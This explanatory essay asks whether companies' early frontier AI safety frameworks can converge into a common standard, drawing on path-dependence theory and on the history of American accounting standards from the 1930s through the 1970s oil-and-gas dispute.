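# Early voluntary AI safety frameworks and later harmonization: what the record of accounting standards shows

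## What are frontier safety frameworks, and what would it mean to harmonize them?

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI company sets out how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and what it does when a model passes a set limit. These risks include help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research faster than people can oversee it. Companies began writing these policies in 2023, when no common standard existed, so each wrote its own. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with advisers from 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least twelve companies with a framework by November 2025. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, the frameworks have since served as a foundation for AI laws in California (SB 53), New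 York (the RAISE Act) and the European Union (the AI Act).

Private rules came first, and public ones are now being added on top of them. It is hard to judge from AI alone whether a dozen companies' frameworks can still develop into a common standard or whether the early versions will remain in place, because the whole history is about three years long. Accounting has a much longer one. American companies once chose their own accounting methods, and people have spent most of a century trying to unify the rules, first within countries and then between them, with mixed results.

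### One case, from risk to decision

Suppose a company wants to release a new model and is assessing its biological risks. It starts with a threat model, which is an account of how the harm could come about. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its closest tracking for harms that meet five criteria. The harm must have a plausible causal path, and the abilities that lead to it must be measurable. It must be new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or irreversible. It must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

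A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology covers a model that gives a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A further threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole engineering process without a human. Both thresholds are defined in words, without test scores.

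Scores come from the evaluation protocol, the full procedure for a test, which covers the tasks, the tools, the effort allowed, the scoring and the rule for interpreting the result. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on "early warning evaluations", with alert thresholds that a model should reach before it gets to the dangerous level. A model that gets one try at a problem without tools looks less capable than the same model with ten tries and a search engine, and an attacker will choose the set-up that gets more out of the model. In October 2024 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts.

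If a model's test results raise a warning and further analysis places it at the High level in biology, OpenAI's framework requires security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system). It also requires protections against misuse before outsiders get access. In practice, these protections include automatic filters that block dangerous requests and answers, special access for vetted users, and paid testing to find ways around the filters.

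At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff then recommends a level of safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the choice. Google decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, partly by considering what rival models already offer. It reasons that if similar public models have few protections, releasing its own probably adds little risk. One company's decision can therefore depend on how lax another company is, which is a practical reason to care about common rules.

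On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out the Critical level of cybersecurity capability for an upcoming model, Astra. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra had met the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so, and needed stronger safeguards. Between those dates, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself. OpenAI had a decent reason to do so, because the 2025 text told it to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but left those safeguards for later. Still, OpenAI was revising the framework while one of its models was approaching a limit the company had set.

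The weakest step in the sequence is probably judging from test results whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) described this problem when it explained the third version of its policy. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution and conceded that its uncertainty was a poor argument for persuading others to act.

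Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in *Safety Frameworks and Standards* when they compared frameworks with international standards for risk management. Companies often don't explain why they chose a threshold or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the later edition of their review that aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits on risk, which frontier safety frameworks typically lack. Even if harmonization gave two companies identically worded thresholds, they could still reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one tested it more thoroughly or interpreted the result more strictly.

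### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy was built on if-then commitments, under which a model that exceeds a certain level of capability becomes subject to stricter safeguards. Anthropic hoped that competitors would write similar policies, and that these would become voluntary industry standards or inform laws. Competitors soon followed. OpenAI (2023) introduced its first Preparedness Framework on December 18, 2023, and the version list on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page begins on May 17, 2024.

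Four days after that, the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary safety commitments. Most of the big American developers signed, and the UK government highlighted signatories from China and the United Arab Emirates. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. It also committed them not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

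The companies set these thresholds themselves. Governments could offer input "as appropriate", and each signatory had to explain how it had arrived at its thresholds. A company could define them by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place, by the setting in which people use the model, or by something else relevant. The main condition was that people should be able to tell whether a model had breached them. A company that lists dangerous abilities and one that estimates the probability of a disaster can therefore both comply in full, even though their thresholds have no common unit of measurement.

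At the same summit, 27 nations separately agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They planned to work on proposals over the following months, so the companies had no common thresholds to start from when they wrote their frameworks.

Ten of the sixteen original signatories appear on the November 2025 list of companies with frameworks. Companies have also kept revising their frameworks. Anthropic's policy had reached its ninth version by July 2026, and Google DeepMind's had reached its fourth by April. These revisions suggest that the texts are not freezing. If anything is becoming fixed, it may be the test set-ups, software and staff habits, which are harder to change than the text.

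### Four arrangements that go by the name of harmonization

A single rulebook is the most demanding form of harmonization. Every company would drop its own framework and follow the same text, with the same risk areas, thresholds and tests. Accountants call it adoption when a country replaces its local rules with a common set, and convergence when two sets of rules stay in force and the bodies that write them gradually remove the differences. Identical rules would make it hard to hide a weak test behind an unusual definition. But every company would also share any mistake in the text, and a useful period of trial and error would end. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the variety among frameworks hinders coordination and standardization but may also reveal which approaches work best.

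A common minimum would be a less demanding form of harmonization. Every company would have to test, for example, whether its models can help people make biological weapons, using a method at least as demanding as an agreed one. If a model's capabilities exceeded an agreed threshold, the company would have to apply at least an agreed level of protection. Companies could keep stricter rules. The minimum would be difficult to set because companies with weak practices will want it low, and a very low minimum would change nothing.

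Conversion keeps each set of rules as it is and adds a way to translate results between them. Accountants do this with a reconciliation, a statement that converts the profit a company reports under one set of rules into the profit it would report under another. This works tolerably well because both sets of rules describe the same transactions in money, so an accountant can go back to the ledger and recalculate. Safety frameworks have no equivalent record to recalculate from. OpenAI's novice threshold in biology sounds a lot like the one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, but a score on one company's test can't be converted into a score on the other's. Someone would usually have to run the model again under the second company's protocol.

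Under mutual recognition, two authorities agree to accept each other's results. A regulator in Brussels could treat a framework that satisfies California's rules as sufficient for Europe. The two sets of rules can differ as long as the authorities trust each other, which makes the arrangement quick and cheap. But it also lets companies choose the most lenient authority, unless the authorities have first agreed on minimum requirements.

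From here on, "harmonization" on its own means the common minimum, together with a shared way of measuring whether a company meets it. The companies' own reasoning supports this sense. Google calls the safety of frontier models a global public good, and warns that some protections work for society only if all relevant organizations provide a similar level. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Its policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it urges countries that regulate to harmonize their governance, "including standards of evidence". The argument that a company cannot be stricter alone seems sound, even though it is convenient for the company. It also explains why a translation table would not be enough, because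 helping readers compare safeguards does not strengthen the weak ones.

### What accounting has to do with it

An accounting standard specifies how a company turns events into figures, such as when a sale counts as revenue or how fast a machine loses value. If two otherwise identical firms each buy a machine for $10 million, and one spreads the cost over five years and the other over ten, the first will report $1 million less profit a year for the first five years. To compare them, an investor needs to know that their methods differ or, better, needs both firms to use the same method. Much the same problem arises when one AI developer gives its model one attempt at a safety test and another gives its model ten.

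Three bodies matter most in this history. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private board in Connecticut, has written the American rules, known as US GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles), since 1973. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, decides which rules companies listed in the United States must follow. It has the legal power to write the rules itself but has mostly left that work to private boards. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private board in London, has written the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) since 2001. Most other large markets use IFRS, but the IASB cannot oblige anyone to apply them, and each country decides whether to require them.

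Accounting standards govern measurement and disclosure. They specify how a company must report a loss, but they do not forbid it from making one. A safety framework sets out how to measure a model and also restricts what the company may do with it. Accounting should therefore be a better guide to the future of thresholds and evaluation protocols than to the future of safeguards. Accountants also mostly record past events, whereas people who test models try to anticipate harms that may never occur.

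Accounting offers two comparisons. In the United States, companies with private accounting methods came under shared rules from the 1930s onward. Between countries, the task was to reconcile complete national rulebooks, such as US GAAP, with an international one, IFRS. Safety frameworks look more like the American companies' private methods. Each company writes about its own products and is free to change its text, and no outside body checks all the frameworks by the same method. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2026 that no standardized external audits of frameworks existed. US GAAP, by contrast, had decades of official interpretation, court cases and trained professionals behind it by the time it faced IFRS.

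The domestic record covers only part of the comparison, though, because AI developers do not share one regulator. The Seoul signatories come from North America, Europe, the Gulf and East Asia, and under the first laws companies already answer to more than one authority. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a document, separate from its own framework, explaining how its practices fit the legal requirements of California and the European Union. If those requirements diverge, the differences will be between governments, and the international record will be the closer guide. The SEC could settle an argument among American companies by refusing to accept their accounts, but nobody had that power between countries, so the IASB had to persuade governments one at a time.

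## Why can an early standard be hard to replace?

Shared accounting rules help a country mainly because other countries use them too. The first country to adopt them pays for the change before any others have joined, so a board that has to persuade governments one at a time has the least to offer the first. Economists call a benefit that grows with the number of other users a network effect. They developed the theory using simpler examples, and researchers have since measured the effect in countries' adoption of IFRS. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, illustrates it with railway track gauges, which are worth more to a railway when more of its connecting lines use the same one.

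Replacing a standard also has a switching cost, which is what a party loses or spends by changing to another standard. Together, the two can produce lock-in, in which an early standard persists because the switching cost is more than any one party will accept, even if another standard would serve everyone better. Economists have argued for forty years about how often such a better alternative exists.

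### The typewriter keyboard

Much of the argument that early standards are hard to replace goes back to the typewriter. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) traced the QWERTY layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who spent about six years improving his machine and rearranged the keys so that the metal arms carrying the letters would jam less often. The gunmaker Remington began manufacturing it in 1873. QWERTY's lead was small at first, with little more than 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s by David's count. Inventors were already building typewriters without the jamming arms, which removed the original reason for the layout.

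Touch typing gave QWERTY a decisive advantage in the late 1880s, because people adapted it to Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. Employers now wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers owned. Each machine sold and each typist trained made QWERTY cheaper to use relative to its rivals. Manufacturers could rearrange their keys at little cost, but trained typists could not easily learn a new layout. So between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well. David calls the three causes technical interrelatedness (the parts have to match), economies of scale, and investments that are hard to reverse.

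Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a later keyboard layout, which August Dvorak and a colleague had patented in 1932. In those experiments, the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. If that figure is right, typists and employers have passed up a very cheap improvement for decades.

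The wording of a safety framework is easier to change than the test set-ups and staff habits built around it. Changing a test also makes new models harder to compare with earlier ones, because the comparison depends on running the same test again.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modeled this kind of story. Two technologies, A and B, compete for newcomers who arrive in random order. Half the newcomers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but both groups benefit more from a technology when more people have already chosen it.

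Suppose each existing user adds 1 to a technology's value, and newcomers who prefer B value it at 10 more than A before counting other users. While the two technologies have similar numbers of users, newcomers choose the one they prefer, and the lead shifts with the order of arrival. Once A is more than ten users ahead, even newcomers who prefer B choose A, and every later choice lengthens A's lead. The same can happen in B's favor. With enough newcomers, one technology is certain to get far enough ahead to win over everyone who arrives later, but nobody can know beforehand which one.

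The critical lead is the strength of the preference divided by the value that each extra user adds, here 10 divided by 1. Stronger network effects therefore bring lock-in sooner. In this model, intervening early also takes a smaller subsidy. When A and B have the same number of users, a small subsidy can decide the outcome. When A is 50 users ahead, someone has to pay more than 40 to get a newcomer who prefers B to choose it, and that amount rises with each further user of A.

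The standard that wins may still be as good as the alternatives. An earlier version of the paper, Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), describes an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Everyone ends up on the same side. Paying a few drivers to switch would be useless and dangerous, but the other side may be no better.

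Unlike Arthur's newcomers, frontier AI companies can revise their choices, and so far no company's framework has displaced the others. If anything becomes locked in, it may be the differences between the frameworks, with each company keeping its own version because the others keep theirs.

### Four companies and a common standard

In an example with invented numbers, four companies each have their own framework and tests. Moving to a common standard would cost each company 30 in new software, retraining and lost comparability with past results. Each company that moves would gain 12 for every other company on the common standard.

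| Companies that move | Gain to each mover | Net result at a cost of 30 | Net result at a cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −30 | −40 |
| 2 | 12 | −18 | −28 |
| 3 | 24 | −6 | −16 |
| 4 | 36 | +6 | −4 |

If switching costs each company 30, the four companies gain 24 in total by switching together. But a company that switches alone loses 30, and if only three switch, each of them loses 6. So each company has a good reason to wait for the others, and none switches first.

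That conclusion holds only if the companies are uncertain about one another. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that firms with identical preferences and full information about one another would not get stuck this way. If three companies had already moved, the fourth would gain 6 by joining them. Knowing this, the third would move if two already had, and by the same reasoning so would the second and the first. But real companies don't know one another's costs or intentions that well. With these numbers, a company should go first only if it thinks each of the other three is more than five-sixths likely to follow (36 × 5/6 = 30).

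Having to switch gradually also makes an early standard harder to replace, because the first users to switch bear a disproportionate share of the burden of temporary incompatibility, as Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed in *Installed Base and Compatibility*. The first company to move might spend two years publishing results that it can't compare with anyone else's, a problem the last company would avoid. Farrell and Saloner called the resulting delay excess inertia. They also described the opposite error, excess momentum, in which newcomers rush to a new standard and strand the people who still depend on the old one. A common safety standard could strand a small developer that had built its tests around a larger company's framework.

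At a cost of 30, the companies mainly need a way to move together. They could sign an agreement that binds nobody until all four have signed, or a regulator could set a date for the switch. This assumes all four want compatibility. In a later survey of switching costs and network effects, Farrell and Klemperer concluded that firms probably choose incompatibility too often. An AI company whose tests are weaker than its rivals' may be happy to keep them hard to compare.

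If accumulated tools and commitments raise the switching cost to 40, each company loses 4 even if all four move together. A joint move stops being worthwhile once the cost exceeds 36, the most a company can gain from having three partners. A fifth company would raise that limit to 48 and make the move worthwhile again, so a standard that attracts new developers early can withstand higher switching costs among existing ones.

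### How institutions add to the cost

Political scientists have tried to explain why rules and organizations tend to become harder to replace over time. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) followed the economic historian Douglass North in arguing that four conditions Arthur had identified for technologies also apply to institutions. Set-up costs are high, people get better at using what they have, they benefit from doing what others do, and they try to pick the option they expect to win.

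An organization's staff learn skills that fit its rules. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compared an organization's communication channels and codes to durable capital equipment, because they take considerable resources to build and last a long time. A safety team's reporting forms, shorthand for risk levels and arrangements with outside testers are assets of this kind. Expectations also make a framework harder to replace. If everyone expects it to last, suppliers and regulators plan around it, which makes it more likely to last.

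Other rules then come to depend on the first one. A law might require a company to follow its own published framework, an auditor might write a checklist from it, and an insurer might base a contract on the checklist. Changing the framework would then impose costs on the legislator, the auditor and the insurer, who may all oppose the change even if the company has no objection. North called such a set of connected rules an institutional matrix and thought that its parts strongly reinforced one another. In the four-company example, these connections could raise a cost from 30 to 40 without anyone deciding to raise it.

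Pierson thought that reversing course is usually harder in politics than in markets. A firm with a bad product loses customers, but a bad rule rarely faces a competing rule that takes its users away. Politics also has nothing like a price to show how well a rule is working. Officials have to deal with the difficulties of a change right away, while the benefits often arrive after they have left. People who write rules also often deliberately make them hard to repeal, because they expect opponents to hold power later.

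Pierson supported this mostly with theory and examples, and some of the examples can be read in more than one way. One is the political scientist Theda Skocpol's count of American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled at least 1% of the population (0.5% for single-gender groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades. This persistence is impressive, but people may have kept joining because the associations were still useful to them.

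Governments can sometimes force a change that individuals would never make alone. Pierson's example is Britain's official shift to metric units, where switching costs were fairly low and the main difficulty was getting everyone to change at once. The four companies face a similar situation at a cost of 30. Pierson was much less confident that governments would be willing or able to act when switching costs are high.

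### When persistence is not a mistake

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have spent much of their careers arguing against the idea that markets often get stuck with bad standards. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they examined the typing experiments behind the keyboard story and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. The argument over the keyboard continues, and in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) complain that David's article fixed misconceptions about it in many people's minds. The Navy's ten-day figure, at least, is too weak to support a general theory.

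Liebowitz and Margolis object more broadly that persistence alone proves very little. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separates three situations that people often confuse. An early choice can last because it was as good as any other, like which side of the road to drive on. It can also turn out to be worse than an alternative, though nobody could have known this at the time. Only the third situation involves a meaningful error, because people know or knew about a better, feasible option and still fail to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis call such an error remediable and think it is rare.

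Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if an error can be remedied, someone can profit by correcting it. In one of Arthur's examples, the first user gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B is better for everyone once it has more than thirty users. If newcomers look only at their immediate payoff, they always choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that people who can foresee the growth will choose B, and that an owner of B can pay early users to join and recover the money later. Video recorders fit this account fairly well. Sony's Betamax format had a virtual monopoly in the United States for nearly two years before the rival VHS format arrived in 1977 with a longer recording time. By mid-1979, VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one.

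Laboratory evidence also supports their view. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran market experiments in 2009 to see how often participants would stay with an inferior product, and they found no cases, according to *Battle of the Keys* (2021) on the history blog Jane Takes On History.

The objection is correct, though limited, for the four companies when the cost of changing frameworks is 40. Each company would lose 4 by changing, so it is sensible for each to keep its own. An observer who calls the four different frameworks a failure has left out the cost of changing them. The companies might wish they had started from a common text, but if nobody in 2023 could tell which tests would prove useful, they would be regretting something they could not have known.

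The conclusion changes if the cost of switching was once 30. The four companies could then have switched together and all benefited. If they knew this and did not switch, they made a remediable error, even though there is nothing left for them to fix today. Liebowitz and Margolis accept this, since their definition includes feasible improvements that people missed in the past. The objection is therefore a reason to examine switching costs early, while a change is still worthwhile.

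Whether a switch is worth making also depends on whose gains are counted. At a cost of 40, the companies together lose 16. If comparable safety tests were worth more than 16 to the public, after subtracting the expense of arranging the change, the switch would be worth making, although the companies would have no reason of their own to make it. This is consistent with Liebowitz and Margolis's test, which uses total social benefit. For safety rules, the total that includes the public is probably more important than the companies' total, because much of the possible harm falls on outsiders.

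The market remedies are also weaker here. Nobody owns a public safety standard the way Sony owned Betamax, so nobody can subsidize the first users and collect from later ones. Pierson made this point about institutions in general. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limited their own finding to private markets and added, "In nonmarket contexts less is known." Safety frameworks fall between market and nonmarket contexts, since private firms write them and governments now attach laws to them. The theory therefore can't settle in advance whether they will become locked in. That requires evidence about particular standards.

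### Four signs of entrenchment

Nobody can observe a switching cost directly, but a rising one should leave traces. These four can be checked in both accounting and AI:

1. Revisions become rare. While change is cheap, people keep correcting their rules. A stable text may simply be a good one, so the sign is stronger when known faults stay in it. In AI, the framework texts and the evaluation protocols need separate checks.

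2. Outsiders build on the document. Laws refer to it, auditors train on it and customers write it into contracts, which adds to the number of people who would have to pay for a change. What they build on matters a great deal. Dependence on one company's wording makes a common standard harder to reach, while dependence on a common minimum makes it harder to abandon.

3. Differences survive a recognized better alternative. This comes closest to the test that Liebowitz and Margolis set, and it requires the parties themselves to accept that the alternative is better. If several companies praised a shared testing method and each went on using its own, that would count. It would still leave open whether they were waiting for one another or had concluded that the change cost too much.

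4. Parties demand exemptions from a common rule. In accounting the result is often a carve-out, a part of a common standard that a jurisdiction leaves out when it adopts the rest. Lobbying takes effort, so a request for an exemption suggests that compliance would be expensive. But a company may also just dislike a strict limit. A request to keep existing tests or reporting formats is better evidence of switching costs than a request for a looser limit.

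## How did American companies come to share one set of accounting rules?

In the early 1930s each American company still chose its own accounting methods. By the end of the 1920s the New York Stock Exchange had persuaded most of its listed companies to hire outside auditors. But the contents of their accounts varied greatly and many gave little detail, according to the accounting historian Zeff in *Evolution of US Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP) 1929-2004*. After the crash of 1929, critics blamed it partly on poor financial information, and the exchange began discussing reform with the accountants' professional body.

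### Choose, disclose and be consistent

In September 1932 a committee of accountants under George O. May proposed to the New York Stock Exchange that each company choose its own accounting methods within broad limits, provided that it disclosed them and applied them the same way every year. The committee had also considered having some competent authority set detailed rules for all companies of a given class, as the government already did for railroads. It called the arguments against doing this for industrial companies in general "overwhelming". The correspondence appears in the American Institute of Accountants' *Audits of Corporate Accounts* (1934).

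The committee knew how much discretion this left companies. Depending on the method, a company's depreciation charge for a given year could vary by 100% or more. Most companies valued unsold goods at cost or market price, whichever was lower, but they could interpret this rule in several ways. Suppose a company holds two items that cost $100 each and would now sell for $80 and $130. If it applies the rule to each item, its stock is worth $180. If it applies the rule to the total, its stock is worth $200. If it had otherwise earned $10, it would report a $10 loss under the first method and a $10 profit under the second.

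May's committee had a reasonable defense of this freedom. It thought few methods, if any, were clearly better than the alternatives. An investor who knew a company's method, and could rely on the company to keep using it, had little reason to care which one it was. The danger was that a company would quietly change methods from one year to the next.

The committee wanted each listed company to write a statement of its accounting methods, detailed enough to guide its accounting staff. The company's board would adopt the statement, which would bind its accounting officers. The company would file it with the exchange, show it to any shareholder who asked, and announce any material change. Auditors would report whether the accounts followed the company's stated methods. Today's AI transparency laws similarly require developers to publish their own frameworks and follow them.

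The broad limits were five principles. One barred a company from counting a profit as income before it had made the sale. Another required it to list money owed by its officers separately. The exchange asked listed companies to have their auditors report on these points, and in October 1933 its committee concluded that the principles were accepted widely enough to expect every listed company to follow them or tell its shareholders that it did not. Agreement probably came quickly because the principles ruled out abuses that few companies wanted to defend in public. The principles did not restrict the choice of depreciation method.

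This policy helped investors compare a company's results from year to year. Comparing two companies that used different methods was much harder. An investor would have had to recalculate one company's profit using the other's method, and a description of a method doesn't include the figures needed to do that. Companies also had no particular reason to adopt one another's methods, so they continued to use different ones, even when they did everything the committee asked.

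### The SEC stops accepting disclosure as a cure

The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 required companies that sold shares to the public to file financial statements. They also created the SEC to enforce this requirement and gave it power over accounting methods. But its chief accountant, Carman Blough, argued that it had neither the time nor the resources to write a rulebook, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Substantial Authoritative Support*. The SEC instead judged accounts case by case, and a company could often keep a doubtful method by explaining it in a footnote.

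A divided SEC changed this on April 25, 1938, with a single paragraph, reprinted in its *Accounting Series Releases* (1968). If a company used a method without "substantial authoritative support" and the amounts mattered, the SEC would presume its accounts were misleading, whatever the footnotes said. If the method had such support but the SEC disagreed with it, the company could keep the method and disclose it, unless the SEC had already published its own position.

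The change was limited because the SEC did not define authoritative support. The policy could rule out a method that no respectable accountant would defend, but two opposite methods could both have authoritative support, and the policy gave no way to choose between them. It also gave the accounting profession a strong reason to organize, because a body that could supply authoritative support would in effect write the rules.

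The accounting profession was slow to agree on common rules. Doron (2011), in *I ask the profession to stand still*, describes leaders who paid little attention to outside opinion until the new securities laws and an audit scandal at the drug company McKesson & Robbins. A more pragmatic generation then took over, under pressure from the SEC and competing professions.

### Two part-time boards

In 1939 the accountants' institute assigned its Committee on Accounting Procedure to issue standards, and the committee produced 51 bulletins over the next twenty years. Robert Eccles and Kazbi Soonawalla, writing in the governance magazine Board Agenda, credit this period with making accounting practice more uniform, but note that the committee had no guiding framework and little independence from the institute. They also describe a regular threat that the SEC would take the job away. In 1959 the institute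 replaced the committee with the Accounting Principles Board, whose members likewise served part-time and kept their other jobs.

The new board started badly. Zeff (2007), in *SEC preempts the Accounting Principles Board in 1965*, explains that the institute reserved the eight largest audit firms' seats almost entirely for their managing partners. Many were not technical specialists, and some did not always read the papers before a meeting. By the end of 1964 the board had issued five opinions, none of which had narrowed the range of accepted practice.

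Accountants disagreed about whether to narrow the range of accepted accounting methods. Leonard Spacek, who ran the audit firm Arthur Andersen, wanted more uniform rules, while Price Waterhouse and Haskins & Sells defended each company's freedom to choose. Manuel Cohen, the SEC's chairman, sided with Spacek and wanted to eliminate alternative methods wherever differences in companies' circumstances did not justify them.

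A dispute between department stores shows why companies rarely gave up a favorable method alone. A store that sold a refrigerator on installments recorded the profit immediately but paid the tax later, as the customer paid. It could list this future tax as a short-term or long-term debt. Listing it as long-term made the store's finances look stronger to lenders. Cohen later counted at least four ways companies reported this tax, each with an auditor's opinion that the accounts followed generally accepted principles.

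In early 1965 Arthur Andersen told its client Montgomery Ward to use the short-term label. Montgomery Ward's president objected that Sears, a much larger rival with a different auditor, did not use it. According to Zeff, Spacek proposed that Montgomery Ward use the label for one year, with the option to switch back if he could not get the board to require it of everyone by the end of 1965. The board unanimously approved the change in June and later backed down. Arthur Andersen then petitioned the SEC, which imposed the short-term label on all companies before the year ended.

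Montgomery Ward was in the same position as the first company to move in the earlier four-company example. It would accept the stricter presentation if its rivals had to use it too, and only the SEC could guarantee that.

### The investment credit, 1962 to 1971

The board had suffered a worse defeat over a tax credit that Congress gave companies in October 1962 for buying new equipment. Suppose a company buys a $1 million machine that will last ten years, and the credit saves it $70,000 in tax. Under the "flow-through" method, the company adds the whole $70,000 to this year's profit. Under the "deferral" method, it adds $7,000 a year for ten years.

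The board chose deferral in December 1962, with 14 of its 20 members in favor. Andrew Barr, by then the SEC's chief accountant, said in a speech the next year that five of the six dissenters wanted the board to allow a compromise as well (Barr, 1963, *Accounting Treatment of Investment Tax Credit on Corporate Financial Statements*). At the time, a company that took the credit had to give up an equal amount of later tax deductions, which at a 52% tax rate would eventually cost it 52 cents for each dollar of credit. The compromise was to count 48% of the credit immediately, or $33,600 in the example, and defer the other $36,400.

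Three of the eight largest audit firms refused to follow the board's opinion, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Investment Credit Fiasco*. Businesses and government officials complained that companies would have less incentive to invest if they could not show the credit in their profits immediately. In January 1963 the SEC declined to back the board. The SEC Historical Society describes the SEC as accepting either method. But according to Barr's account from the time, which is probably more reliable, the SEC accepted deferral or the 48% compromise, and accepted full flow-through only from companies in regulated industries.

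The board accepted full flow-through in March 1964, after Congress had stopped the credit from reducing later deductions. Spacek dissented, complaining that neither the board nor the SEC had expressed any concern for investors. The board tried again to impose a single method in 1967 and 1971. Congress ended the attempt with the Revenue Act of 1971, which said that no federal agency's reporting rules could force a taxpayer to use a particular method for the credit. The text in the Congressional Record (1971) also required companies to disclose the method they used, so for this one item Congress had written May's policy of free choice and disclosure into law.

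Switching costs explain little of this. The credit was new in 1962, so no company had old records or trained staff to protect. Companies wanted higher reported profits, and the government wanted companies to invest. A common rule can therefore fail in its first weeks if enough powerful people dislike the result, even before companies are locked into another method.

### A full-time board with the SEC behind it

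By the early 1970s the Accounting Principles Board had run into trouble again, particularly over mergers. In March 1972 a study group recommended replacing it, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) took over the following year. Its members were full-time and paid, and they had to leave their firms and companies, so they no longer had clients who might complain about how they voted.

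In December 1973, the SEC's *Statement of Policy on the Establishment and Improvement of Accounting Principles* announced that the SEC would treat the standards of the new board, FASB, as having substantial authoritative support and any contrary practice as having none. The 1938 test had let a company look for support in textbooks, industry practice and the opinions of sympathetic experts. Once FASB had ruled on a question, those sources could no longer justify a different method. The SEC also kept the earlier boards' rulings in force until FASB changed them, so companies did not have to wait for a complete new rulebook.

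The SEC allowed some exceptions. Under the accountants' code of ethics, an auditor had to accept a departure from the standards if unusual circumstances meant that following them would mislead readers. A critical law journal note, *SEC Accounting Series Release No. 150*, pointed out that the SEC adopted the policy without first asking for public comment.

This arrangement combined a private board's expertise with a regulator's power to refuse a company's accounts. It came 41 years after May's letter. For most of that time, the profession had a body that could recommend a common method but none that would reliably enforce it.

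### Two ways to account for a dry well

FASB soon learned that the SEC's support had limits. After the 1973 oil embargo, Congress wanted comparable information about energy companies. In 1975 it passed a law that required the SEC to arrange uniform accounting for oil and gas producers, and the SEC could rely on FASB to do this. Producers used two main methods, which differed in how they treated dry wells.

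Suppose a company drills two wells for $10 million each. One is dry. The other produces oil evenly for ten years and brings in $4 million a year after running costs. Under the "successful efforts" method, the company charges the dry well against profit immediately and spreads only the cost of the good well over its ten years, at $1 million a year. Under the "full cost" method, the company treats the dry well as part of the price of finding the oil and spreads the whole $20 million, at $2 million a year. Ignoring tax, it reports these profits:

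| Method | Year 1 | Each year from 2 to 10 | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful efforts | −$7 million | $3 million | $20 million |
| Full cost | $2 million | $2 million | $20 million |

Although the wells, the oil and the cash are identical, a lender looking at the first year would see a large loss under successful efforts and a modest profit under full cost. Most large oil companies used successful efforts, because they had enough wells and other businesses that a dry well had little effect on their total profit. Full cost was more popular with smaller independent producers, for which one dry well could dominate a year's results.

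In December 1977 FASB's Statement No. 19 required all oil and gas companies to use a form of successful efforts. The independents argued that volatile profits would make it harder to raise money, so they would drill less. The Departments of Energy and Justice raised concerns about the effect on competition. The SEC held its own hearings, and in August 1978 it declined to impose FASB's choice. It decided that neither method gave investors enough information, because both recorded what a company had spent on drilling rather than the value of the oil it had found.

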